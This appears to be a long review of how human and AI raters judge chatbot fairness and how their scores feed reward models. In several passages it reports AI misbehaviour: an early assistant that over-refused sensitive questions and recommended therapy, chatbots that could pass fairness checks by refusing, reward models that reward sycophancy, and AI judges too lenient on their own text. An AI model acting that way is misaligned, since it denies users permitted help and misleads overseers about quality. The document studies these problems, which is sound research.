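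The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat a person's 20 answers as independent, the same weakness that Maurer and colleagues corrected in POPQUORN. Yet 8.5% of raters answered "unfair" for every pair, often explaining that they opposed content moderation altogether. If such personal tendencies accounted for a tenth of the variance in answers, the true standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large. The differences for age, independents and high school graduates would probably still be significant, but the difference between white and non-white raters' guesses would not.

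Those free-speech answers also show that a fairness judgement reveals little about the reasons behind it. Someone who wants both comments deleted and someone who wants neither deleted will both call it unfair to delete only one.

The group mentioned in the comments mattered more than most characteristics of the raters. When a pair differed by gender, the odds of a "not unfair" answer were 0.68 times those for pairs that differed by race, or 0.81 times for the guesses. The odds for pairs that differed by religion were close to those for pairs that differed by race. Raters disagreed most about mixed pairs, such as one comment about Catholics and another about women. A developer who tests a chatbot mainly with prompts about men and women may therefore find more agreement among raters about what is fair than one who uses prompts about race.

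Asking raters for a guess can also hide their disagreement. One comment ended with "God bless America" and its counterpart with "Allah bless America". Raters' own views were split (0.63 on the disagreement measure), but their guesses were nearly unanimous (0.14, the score when 12 of 13 answers match).

### Classifiers trained on different groups' answers

Lerner and colleagues next trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, to predict whether raters would call unequal treatment of a pair unfair. They built each one on BERT, an older language model, and trained it on the answers of one group, such as women or Republicans. They also trained a control classifier on everyone's answers.

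Classifiers trained on the 1,500 contentious pairs alone did little better than chance, so the researchers added easier pairs from the earlier dataset. For most of those pairs, raters had only guessed what the average American would consider fair, so the researchers trained all the classifiers on guesses. A classifier trained on Republicans' answers therefore predicts what Republicans think other Americans consider fair, and may not accurately predict what Republicans themselves consider fair.

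The classifiers were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on "unfair" pairs and on "not unfair" pairs, for which guessing gives 50%. Classifiers did not consistently do best on the group whose answers they were trained on. Both classifiers predicted white raters' answers better than non-white raters' answers. The one trained on non-white raters' answers scored 58.1% on white raters and 55.6% on non-white raters, while the one trained on white raters' answers scored 66.5% on white raters and 58.4% on non-white raters.

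Classifiers trained on different groups' answers differed significantly in accuracy by gender, race and age when tested on everyone's answers. Lerner and colleagues take this as a sign that differences in fairness judgements carry over into models. However, two thirds of the raters were white, so the classifiers for white and non-white raters learned from very different amounts of data. The researchers also tuned the training settings separately for each group. Either of these could change accuracy even if the groups held identical views. A more direct test would be to train the classifiers on equal amounts of data and count the pairs on which they gave opposite answers.

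The researchers also built an ensemble that took the majority vote of the nine group classifiers. They compared it with the control classifier on 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics. The ensemble was significantly better for nine of these and significantly worse for none. Among older white independent women, for example, its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 63.2% for the control. But for two of the nine combinations, the ensemble's accuracy was only 50.1% and 51.5%, which is close to guessing. Another of the nine, non-white Republican women aged 38 or over, contained only five people.

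Lerner and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helps by giving small groups more weight. That may explain part of the gain, but the ensemble also improved accuracy for the largest groups, and several models voting together often beat a single model regardless of their training data. Comparing the ensemble with nine classifiers trained on random sets of raters would show how much of the gain came from grouping raters by demographics.

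### Later evidence on removing comments

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on equal treatment. In the nearest later study, *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed 16,221 Americans' judgments about which of 102,463 comments should be removed. After allowing for the comment and the rater's other characteristics, they estimated that women wanted a comment removed 33% of the time and men 30%. The figure was 39% for Asian raters, 35% for Black raters and 33% for Hispanic raters, all higher than for white raters.

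These results are consistent with Lerner and colleagues' finding of no gender difference, because women could want more comments removed than men do and still agree with men on which pairs deserve the same treatment. Chen and Lee also found that women and Asian raters wanted more comments removed even though they did not perceive the comments as more toxic. Toxicity scores, removal decisions and judgements of equal treatment are separate measurements, so developers shouldn't substitute one for another.

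Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of 20 people drawn from these raters. For each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when teams were 10% men, but by only 12% when they were 90% men. Black raters benefited least from moderation even when the teams matched the US population. Part of the advantage for well-represented groups may come from raters agreeing with themselves, since the raters who made the decisions also supplied the toxicity scores. Still, the simulation illustrates how a rater pool can treat groups unequally without any rater intending to.

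### How people use a number scale

A numerical fairness score adds a further difficulty, because one person's 3 may be another's 4. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain a method called Rasch measurement, which tries to separate the rater from the thing rated. They apply it to the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about comments drawn from a set of 50,070. The model is:

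log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = comment − question − rater − threshold k

P(k) is the probability that a rater picks point k on the scale, and P(k−1) is the probability that they pick the point below. The first term is how hateful the comment is, and the second is how hard the question is to agree with. The third is the rater's severity, or how much it takes for them to call something hateful. The threshold is the extra step needed to move up to point k.

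If a comment sits one unit above the combined values of a yes-or-no question and its threshold, a rater with a severity of 0 says yes with odds of 2.7 to 1, or 73% of the time. The rate falls to 50% at a severity of 1 and 27% at a severity of 2. Given each rater's severity, the model can estimate the same hatefulness from all three. Estimating severity requires raters to have scored some of the same comments, so the dataset includes 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each.

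A single severity number can't represent someone who is strict only about remarks aimed at one group. Simpler corrections have the same limit. Subtracting each rater's average score, for example, makes habitually low scorers match the others. If a rater scores everything low because the chatbot treats people like them badly, the subtraction removes the evidence of that treatment.

The thresholds show whether people use all the points on a scale. A comment should need more of the quality being measured to get "strongly agree" than to get "agree". When the thresholds come out in the wrong order, at least one point is never the most likely answer, so it adds little information. Eight of the ten hate speech questions worked better after researchers merged some of the answers. They cut the question about genocide from five answers to two because human raters' thresholds did not work properly.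 AI raters had disordered thresholds on the question about violence even though their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76), so high agreement doesn't show that a scale works.

A fairness score of 3 out of 5 is particularly ambiguous, because it could mean that the answer is partly unfair, that fairness isn't relevant to it, or that the rater can't tell. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. If the same holds for fairness scores, some of the 3s are missing answers, and including them moves the average towards the middle. A separate "can't tell" option would keep them out of the average.

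Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the answers scored above 4. Many got a 7, so raters could not give a better answer a higher score.

A longer scale does not necessarily help. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people scored items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100 under otherwise identical instructions. Their scores agreed best with AI judges' scores on the shortest scale. This doesn't prove that the shortest scale is more accurate, since people and AI judges can make the same mistakes. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, one person using a 100-point scale scored the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. That is an extreme case. On the five-point scale in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional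 Lens* (2026), raters who saw a pair again changed their scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average.

Even careful raters often differ by a point. For *Clash of Languages* (2026), two raters independently scored the political leaning of 95 English passages on a five-point scale. They gave different scores about 40% of the time but were within one point about 90% of the time, for an alpha of 0.60. That is enough agreement to compare averages over many passages, but not to reject a single answer because it scored 3 when the cut-off is 4.

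Developers can try to align raters before they start the main work. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three people rating voice assistants each scored the same five sessions alone on eight qualities. They then discussed their disagreements with a moderator and agreed on how to read the guidelines before scoring the full set of 209 sessions. A meeting like this can clear up misunderstandings. On a contested question about fairness, it can also lead everyone to adopt the most confident person's view, and the later ratings would then share that person's bias. Keeping the scores from before the meeting would let a developer see what the discussion changed.

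### Scores against choices

Scores and choices don't always favour the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point to research from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher number. Bansal and colleagues looked for the same effect in feedback on chatbots. Thirteen people scored answers one at a time, and 13 others saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called a tie. The researchers then turned the scores into choices, so that a 5 beat a 4, and compared them with the second group's choices for 500 pairs.

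Scores and choices gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. They favoured opposite answers in 14.2%, and in the other 45% one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Bansal and colleagues describe the combined mismatch as an inconsistency of about 60%, but most of it comes from these ties.

The two formats also used different raters, so some of the inconsistency must be ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the choice format, they gave half credit if only one side had called a tie. By that rule, a fourth rater agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. Applying the same rule to their figures comparing scores with choices gives about 63% agreement. The comparison is rough, because two combined verdicts should agree more often than a single rater and a combined verdict, but it suggests that the format accounts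 for much less of the inconsistency than the headline figure implies.

Format probably still has some effect. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its judgments were consistent for only 42% of the pairs, and it reversed its preference in 9%. Different raters can't explain the inconsistency, though an AI judge may respond to format differently from a person. Bansal and colleagues concluded from raters' explanations of a few cases that people weighed an answer's qualities differently in the two formats.

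The format also affected which training method seemed to work better, with training on choices showing an advantage only when people also judged by choosing. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. They compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, the small model won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people judged by scoring, the two reward models brought similar gains of 5.0 and 4.3 points.

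Later comparisons can have the same problem. *GenArena* (2026) reports that when AI judges compared images in pairs, their rankings had a 0.86 correlation with human preferences, compared with 0.36 when they scored each image separately. But the human preferences came from an online arena where people vote between two outputs, which favours judges that also compare outputs in pairs.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found little difference between scores and choices when each was used well. On a standard benchmark, its best reward model trained on scores reached 93.0, its best trained on choices reached 92.7, and a model that used both reached 93.7. The best model trained on choices also used how strongly raters preferred one answer, which made the two formats more alike.

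*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) also combines scores with comparisons. Its model treats a score as a comparison between the item and an imaginary neutral item, whose position it learns from the data. In simulations with a fixed budget, using both formats worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most. Quick scores identified the promising items, and the more laborious comparisons then ranked them. However, the model assumes the same neutral point for every rater, so it doesn't by itself correct for raters who score more strictly than others.

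### What a score adds and what it costs

Scores can record how much fairer one answer is than another. If one answer is mildly patronizing and another is openly racist, a choice between them records only that the first is better, while scores of 4 and 1 show that the gap is wide. Scores can also show that neither answer is acceptable, which a choice between the two cannot. If both are racist, for example, a rater can give each a 1.

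Scores from different raters are hard to compare. Suppose one rater gives answer A a 4 and another gives answer B a 3. If the second rater usually scores a point and a half lower than the first, B is probably the fairer answer. Asking each rater to choose between the two answers avoids this problem. Developers who want to measure the strength of a preference without numbers can ask how much better the preferred answer is, although "much better" may also mean different things to different people. A later section discusses whether a finer scale produces a better model.

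To measure equal treatment, a developer could have the same person score both answers in a matched pair and use the difference. If a chatbot's advice gets a 5 when the user is a man and a 3 when the user is a woman, subtracting the scores cancels out the rater's general strictness and leaves a gap of 2. The rater should not know which answers form a pair until they have scored both, since seeing them together may change the scores. The developer would also need to keep both scores, because two equally insulting answers would have a difference of zero.

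## Using several independent rounds of raters

A developer who doubts that one group of raters can judge fairness could have several separate groups score a model's answers for fairness in successive rounds, and train the model partly on their scores. The hope is that different groups make different mistakes, so later rounds offset some of the errors of earlier ones.

The proposal has no standard published form, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, though its parts exist separately. Developers already collect ratings in successive rounds, and researchers have built fairness terms into reward models and trained other models to give fairness scores. The case for combining them therefore rests on statistics, experiments with individual parts, and analogies such as the peer review of scientific papers.

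### Scoring the same answers again or scoring new ones

Developers could run the rounds with or without retraining the model in between. Without retraining, the steps would be:

1. The developer collects, say, 1,000 answers from one version of the model, including answers to matched prompts that differ only in the user's group.
2. A group of raters scores each answer from 1 to 5 for fairness without seeing anyone else's scores.
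3. Another group, recruited separately, scores the same answers under the same instructions. More groups may follow.
4. The developer compares the groups' scores, combines them and trains the model on the result.

Raters in every round judge the same answers, so a reliable difference between rounds must come from the raters or their working conditions. Repeating the rounds therefore helps measure the raters, but it gives no information about how the model will behave after training.

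With retraining, the steps would be:

1. A group of raters scores answers from version 1 of the model.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict those scores and uses it to train version 2.
3. A new group scores version 2's answers.
4. The developer refits the reward model on both sets of scores and trains version 3.

Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those the raters saw, so having raters score each new version's answers helps keep the reward model accurate. But if the raters also change between rounds and the average score rises from 3.4 to 3.8, the new version may be fairer or the new raters may be more lenient.

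Suppose one group of raters gives version 1 of a model an average score of 3.4, and a new group later gives version 2 an average of 3.8. The model may have improved, or the new raters may be more lenient. The developer can separate the two explanations by mixing some of version 1's answers into the second round without marking them. If the new raters give those answers an average of 3.7, they are 0.3 points more lenient than the first group, and the model has improved by only 0.1. This assumes that the new raters are equally lenient towards old and new answers.

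### Adding fairness to the reward

The simplest way to use the scores in training is to add them to the reward for helpfulness:

reward = helpfulness + λ × mean fairness score

The constant λ (lambda) sets how much helpfulness the developer would give up for one point of fairness. Suppose answer A has a helpfulness reward of 2.0 and a mean fairness score of 3, while answer B has 1.4 and 4. A wins by 3.5 to 3.4 if λ is 0.5, but B wins by 5.4 to 5.0 if λ is 1. The raters' scores are the same in both cases, so the developer can't determine the right λ by adding more rounds. As with helpfulness, a reward model would have to predict the mean fairness score during reinforcement learning.

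Multiplying helpfulness by fairness is another option, but the result then depends on where each scale starts. In the example, A would win by 6.0 to 5.6. If the developer renumbered the fairness scale to run from 0 to 4, the fairness scores would become 2 and 3, and B would win by 4.2 to 4.0. Adding the scores avoids this problem, because shifting every fairness score by the same amount doesn't change the gap between the totals.

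*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) describes both forms. One version adds a fairness term to the reward model's training objective, and the other multiplies the objective by that term. This is probably the published work closest to the proposal, but its fairness term comes from a formula rather than from raters' scores.

Setting λ too high could make a chatbot useless on sensitive subjects. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a similar problem in early versions of its assistant, which gave the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The developers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts about helpfulness.

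A fairness score could have the same effect. A chatbot that refuses both prompts in a matched pair treats them equally, and raters who see nothing prejudiced in a refusal may give the refusals a 5.

### What averaging removes

More ratings reduce random error, but by how much depends on whether the raters' errors are related. Suppose each rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters on the same answer have a correlation of ρ (rho). The sum of n errors has a variance of nσ² from the individual errors, plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

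variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With σ at 1 and ρ at 0.2, the variance of the average rating is 0.47 for three ratings and 0.28 for ten. It never falls below 0.2, however many ratings the developer collects, because the whole group shares a fifth of each rater's error variance and averaging reduces only the rest. The shared error might come from everyone misreading the same ambiguous sentence. Averaging ten of these ratings reduces the variance less than averaging four independent ones would, and averaging even a thousand reduces it no more than averaging five independent ones.

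Drawing raters from two pools can overcome this limit. The table's figures apply when half the ratings come from each pool and the two pools' errors are unrelated to each other.

| Number of ratings | Unrelated errors | One pool, ρ = 0.2 | Two pools, each with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

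Ten ratings from two such pools are more precise than any number of ratings from one. This is the best statistical argument for using separate groups, but it depends on whether the pools really differ. If errors also had a correlation of 0.1 between pools, the variance for ten ratings would be 0.23 instead of 0.18. The argument doesn't require successive rounds, since both groups could work at the same time.

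The formula covers errors that vary from answer to answer. A constant bias shared by a pool of raters stays the same when more raters are added from that pool. If one pool scores confident-sounding answers 0.4 points too high, adding an equally large pool that scores them 0.2 points too low reduces the average bias to 0.1 points. But if the second pool scores them 0.6 points too high, the average bias rises to 0.5 points.

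In practice, the developer can see the gap between two pools' scores but not each pool's bias. The pools with biases of 0.4 and −0.2 differ by 0.6 points, but so would pools with biases of 0.6 and 0, or of 0 and −0.6. A 0.6-point gap means that at least one pool is off by 0.3 points or more, but the developer can't tell which. If the pools disagree because their raters hold different values, there may be no correct score to measure bias against.

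An experiment with AI raters shows both the benefit and the limit of averaging. In *StackingNet*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models rate photographs of faces for 13 attributes, such as "happy" or "threatening", and combined the ratings using weights learned from 14 human-labelled examples per attribute. For each attribute, they measured the average error for the racial group with the least accurate ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the attributes, this error was 0.164 for the best single model and 0.122 for the combination. For "trustworthy", however, combining the ratings raised it from 0.150 to 0.175. Li and colleagues explain that a bias shared by the models remains when their ratings are combined and can grow.

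The human ratings used as the correct answers have a similar weakness. They came from 1,087 people, and about 70 rated each face, which is enough to remove most individual quirks. But nobody can read trustworthiness from a face, so the average may largely record a stereotype that the raters share. A combination of models that matched the average perfectly would reproduce that stereotype.

### How raters lose their independence

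If a developer recruits two groups of different people through the same vendor, with the same screening test and pay, the groups will probably share many tendencies. Identical instructions can also give both groups the same bias. InstructGPT's instructions, for example, may have led raters to reward humility too much. Changing the instructions between rounds would reduce that risk, but then the developer couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from the raters or the instructions.

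Seeing earlier scores is another threat to independence. Anchoring is people's tendency to start from a number and adjust too little away from it. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, looked for this tendency in 108 researchers, who each reviewed the same fake computer science paper. A control group saw an animated chart in which a new method improved results by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame of the chart that showed an improvement of only 0.02. After this group submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the working animation and let them revise their scores.

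The frozen chart lowered the initial scores. In random pairs of one reviewer from each group, the control reviewer scored the paper's evaluation higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. After the revisions, this figure was 49%, and it was 50% for the overall score. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues had expected anchoring but found no significant evidence of it.

This is mildly reassuring for developers who let raters correct their own scores. However, the frozen chart had only a small initial effect on the overall score (59%, p = 0.058), so the trial could easily have missed partial anchoring. The trial also gave reviewers a clear reason to change their minds, whereas a rater in a later round who sees another rater's score of 2 out of 5 gets no new facts about the answer.

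Evidence is mixed on whether other people's scores influence reviewers. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers, and several studies of grant applications in which disagreement fell sharply after discussion. They also cite a randomized trial at ICML, a machine learning conference, that found no evidence that reviewers followed the herd in discussions.

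Even a moderate pull towards an earlier score would make the average less reliable. Suppose ten raters have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, but nine of them see the tenth's score and move 30% of the way towards it. The tenth rater's original score then makes up 37% of the average instead of 10%. The variance of the average rises from 0.10 to 0.18, although the raters appear to agree more.

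A rater can be right to move towards someone else's score, because an earlier rater may have recognized a slur that the later one missed. If raters discuss their scores, the developer should keep the independent scores they gave beforehand, as with calibration meetings.

Fatigue, a possible problem in Kern and colleagues' experiment, can also lead raters to make similar errors. If everyone scores 200 answers in the same order, tiredness affects the same answers for everyone, and averaging the scores doesn't remove the error. Giving each rater a different random order spreads the effect across all the answers, so it doesn't distort comparisons between them. Shorter sessions would reduce the fatigue itself.

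### How retraining amplifies a shared taste

Retraining between rounds can turn a slight preference shared by raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and the raters' shared preference for confidence gives those answers an extra reward of b. Let β be the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of a confident answer are multiplied by exp(b/β).

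Suppose b is 0.4, β is 0.5, and each round measures the penalty from the latest model. Each round then multiplies the odds of a confident answer by about 2.2, so the share of confident answers goes from 50% to 69%, then 83%, then 92%, although the raters' taste never changes. If the developer always measures the penalty from the original model, the share stays at 69% after the first round. Reducing the bias also helps. With an extra reward of 0.1, as in the example of two pools with opposite biases, the share would reach only 65% after three rounds, even if each round started from the latest model.

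Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a single round can have a large effect. They used questions designed to provoke known errors of judgement. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

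The researchers simulated raters who preferred the mistaken answer three times out of four, then trained a small language model on those preferences. The model's accuracy on the test questions fell from 42.4% to about 1.8%, even though a quarter of the simulated choices had favoured the correct answer. When the simulated raters were evenly split, its accuracy after training was 47.9%. Real raters' biases may be weaker or less consistent, but the experiment shows that a trained model doesn't simply reproduce the proportions in its raters' choices.

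### Planting test items

Developers can check raters for bias by planting items that differ only in the group they mention or the style they use. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products and surveyed another 267. One team was building essay-grading software trained on human graders' scores and suspected that irrelevant factors influenced those graders. An engineer on the team suggested rewriting essays in another group's style or dialect without changing their content, mixing them in with the real ones, and checking whether the scores changed.

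This was only an idea, but 68% of survey respondents said tools for simulating such changes would be very or extremely useful. A chatbot developer could plant pairs of answers that differ only in whether they address a man or a woman. Different raters could score the two versions, or the same rater could score them on different days.

Planted items are better for auditing a pool than for auditing one rater. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point, reliably detecting a gap of 0.3 points takes around 175 scores for each version, which a pool can easily provide. But with ten planted pairs per rater, an unbiased rater's average gap would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a developer who dismissed everyone with a gap of 0.4 would lose many fair raters.

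The items can also be biased. If a rewritten essay caricatures the dialect it imitates or loses some of the original meaning, a lower score could be reasonable. The developer also decides which groups to test. One developer told Holstein and colleagues that nobody on the team had expertise in all types of bias, especially across cultures.

Guessing people's demographic groups adds another source of error. Another team in the study had built a tool that estimated sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it. Interviewees worried that such auditing tools could introduce their own biases and would need to be audited too.

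Similar tests work on chatbots at scale. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* used a language model to look for harmful stereotypes and other differences in how six models responded to users of two genders and four races. The study covered 66 tasks and millions of interactions, and human annotations supported the language model's findings. It also found that reinforcement learning after the initial training significantly reduced these biases. This suggests feedback can make a chatbot fairer, though the study didn't test repeated human fairness scores.

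### Screening and weighting raters

Another remedy is to give unreliable raters less influence. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave ten people a 20-question reasoning test, then had them judge in two rounds whether the same GPT-4 answers were correct. High scorers on the test repeated 92% of their judgements in the second round, compared with 45% for low scorers. They also differed from the answer key on 8% of items, compared with 34% for low scorers.

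The researchers recommend screening raters, auditing their consistency and weighting their ratings by reliability. The sample was only ten people, and one doctoral student wrote the whole answer key. The paper also describes the more reliable raters as legal experts and the others as members of the general population, so professional training could explain some of the difference. Still, the low scorers' result is striking, because someone tossing a coin would repeat about half of their judgements. This result is a good reason to have raters judge some items twice.

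The tasks had right and wrong answers, however, and Alsagheer and colleagues acknowledge that subjective questions can have several valid perspectives. Without an answer key, a developer might measure reliability by how close each rater comes to the group's average. If seven careful raters give an answer a 4 for fairness and three equally careful raters give it a 2, the plain average is 3.4. Weighting each rater by the inverse of their distance from that average raises it to 3.7. The three raters lose influence because they are in the minority, and a second round of weighting would reduce their influence further. Measuring each rater's consistency with their own earlier answers avoids this problem, although a consistently prejudiced rater would still appear reliable.

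Horter and colleagues weight individual choices instead of people. They multiply the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability number for each choice, so a choice with a reliability near 0 teaches the reward model almost nothing. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets the reliability as follows:

reliability = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

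The threshold θ (theta) is the value of D at which reliability is one half, and k sets how sharply reliability falls as D passes θ. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a reliability of 0.95, and a choice with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. Because D depends on the chosen answer, a rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps nearly full weight.

When three quarters of the simulated choices were mistaken, this method raised the share of correct answers from about 1.8% to 67.6%. When five in six were mistaken, the model still got 53.5% right. The gains depended on how well the judge detected each type of bias. Correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by one point at most for the four types on which it did barely better than guessing, or worse.

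This is a strong result for questions with known answers, but it doesn't show that the method would work for fairness. The researchers left out examples of stereotyping because they considered it a social rather than a cognitive bias. They also used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to correct the judge when it systematically picked the wrong side. A developer would have no agreed labels for a contested fairness question, so the judge could discount raters just because their answers differed from its own. Horter and colleagues warn of paternalism when an AI model overrules people's explicit feedback.

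### Fairness constraints in the reward model

Instead of correcting the ratings, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, constrain the reward model that learns from them. Their method, FARO, adds a second penalty to the usual one for predicting raters' choices badly:

total penalty = prediction penalty + weight × unfairness

Unfairness is a gap in the reward model's behaviour between demographic groups, beyond a tolerance that the developer sets. The weight increases during training for as long as the gap exceeds the tolerance. The developer picks one of three definitions of a fair reward model:

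- Demographic parity: the model gives the answers that people preferred the same average probability in every group.
- Equalized odds: the same condition applies separately to the pairs that the model ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly.
- Counterfactual fairness: the same condition applies within each category of an attribute that the developer allows to matter, such as age.

If the model assigns an average probability of 70% to men's choices and 62% to women's, for example, demographic parity requires it to close the gap. It could do so by predicting women's choices better or men's choices worse.

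Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. Some of these questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that chooses a particular person may be relying on a stereotype. On these questions, the original Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, had a bias score of 14.73, where 0 means no bias. The score was 6.81 with demographic parity, 10.55 with counterfactual fairness and 12.96 with equalized odds. Accuracy changed by about one point at most. Two other small models also became less biased with each of the three fairness definitions.

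These comparisons use the original language models as the baseline, not reward models trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from PRISM. The differences between the three definitions are better evidence that the constraints matter. They also show that the choice of definition matters, because their ranking changed from test to test. When the reward model picked the best of ten Gemma answers to prompts about many identities, equalized odds reduced toxicity the most and demographic parity the least.

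The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, a fairer reward model leads to a language model that is at least as fair, apart from a small margin of error. But their main experiments used the reward model to choose between answers, not to retrain the language model.

FARO needs a group label for every comparison, and wrong labels would make it equalize across the wrong groups. Part of the margin of error depends on how many comparisons come from the smallest group, and halving that part takes four times as many. A developer planning another round therefore has a reason to recruit from the smallest group instead of enlarging every group equally. The constraints only equalize how well the model predicts each group's choices, so if every group's raters share a prejudice, a reward model could satisfy all three fairness definitions and still reward that prejudice.

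### Fairness scores from a model

AI models can score far more text than people can, which makes repeated scoring easier. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased. The steps came from four language models answering BBQ questions. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the labels.

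They used this model to weigh finished answers, not to train a chatbot. For each decision, a language model produced 32 chains of reasoning, and chains with higher fairness scores got more weight in the final vote. In one test, the language model predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend. Weighting by fairness reduced the gap between Black and white defendants in false predictions of reoffending by 25% to 75%, without reducing accuracy. An unweighted majority vote sometimes widened such gaps compared with a single chain, which also suggests that repetition alone doesn't remove a shared bias.

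The labels are less convincing. Three of the paper's authors each labelled 100 steps. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 75% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had called 79% of all steps unbiased. If the three people did so equally often, a labeller that always answered "unbiased" would agree with them 79% of the time. On the same assumption, agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.25 between GPT-4o-mini and people and about 0.64 between people.

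GPT-4o-mini often labelled a step as biased merely because it mentioned a group, and it missed prejudice that was only implied. In one case, a chain of reasoning that mentioned a racial stereotype but decided on other grounds scored slightly lower than one that relied on the stereotype. If a developer used such scores in training, a chatbot could learn to avoid mentioning race or religion, even when a user asks for help with discrimination. Using the scores in training would be riskier than using them to weigh finished answers, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the scoring model rewards, even when that model is wrong.

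A model may also be too lenient when it scores its own text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024), older OpenAI models identified far fewer biased responses when told they had written the text themselves. Developers can at least avoid telling the scoring model where an answer came from. They could also keep some human raters and plant matched pairs among the items that the model scores, as they would for people.

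### Editing a biased reward model

If a reward model has already learned a taste that its raters share, a developer can try to remove that taste. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining. A reward model's last layer calculates the reward as a weighted sum of a long list of numbers representing the answer. BiasReducer finds the pattern in those numbers that goes with an attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and adjusts the weights so that the pattern affects the reward less. For each new dataset, it selects the attributes that seem to affect the reward most.

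The researchers tested five reward models on three benchmarks designed to expose such biases. Average accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the better answer higher, rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from about 33% to 51%, was on a test built from human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. Some edited models still scored the worse answer higher in most of that test's pairs, while the best one was right about 70% of the time. Language models trained with an edited reward model were also less wordy and sycophantic, and their answers were of similar quality, according to an AI judge.

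An edit can remove something useful along with the bias. Longer answers are often more thorough, for example, so a reward model that ignores length may undervalue an answer that needs to be long. To limit such damage, BiasReducer chooses the strongest edit that keeps the loss of accuracy on existing preference data within a fixed limit. But if the raters who produced that data shared the bias, removing it also lowers the measured accuracy, so the limit can prevent BiasReducer from fully removing the bias.

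The developer also has to list the attributes in advance, and those tested concern the style of an answer, not how it treats demographic groups. To extend the method to fairness, a developer would have to find a pattern for something like condescension towards older users. This would require examples that people agree are condescending, so the developer would again face the problem of choosing raters.

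### Testing the proposal directly

A direct test would have to separate the effect of using different pools from the effect of retraining between rounds. A developer could train four copies of a model with the same total number of fairness ratings and the same λ:

| | Ratings collected before training | Ratings collected in rounds, with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One pool | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| Several pools | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |

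If the improvement comes from using different pools of raters, copies 3 and 4 should treat matched prompts more equally than copies 1 and 2. If retraining amplifies a taste the raters share, copy 2 should show more of that taste than copy 1, and copy 4 should show less of it than copy 2. Raters from pools that supplied no training scores would have to judge the results, because the original raters would tend to approve of a model that shares their biases. The new raters should also score helpfulness, so that a copy can't get a better result by refusing to answer.

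## Combining ratings that disagree

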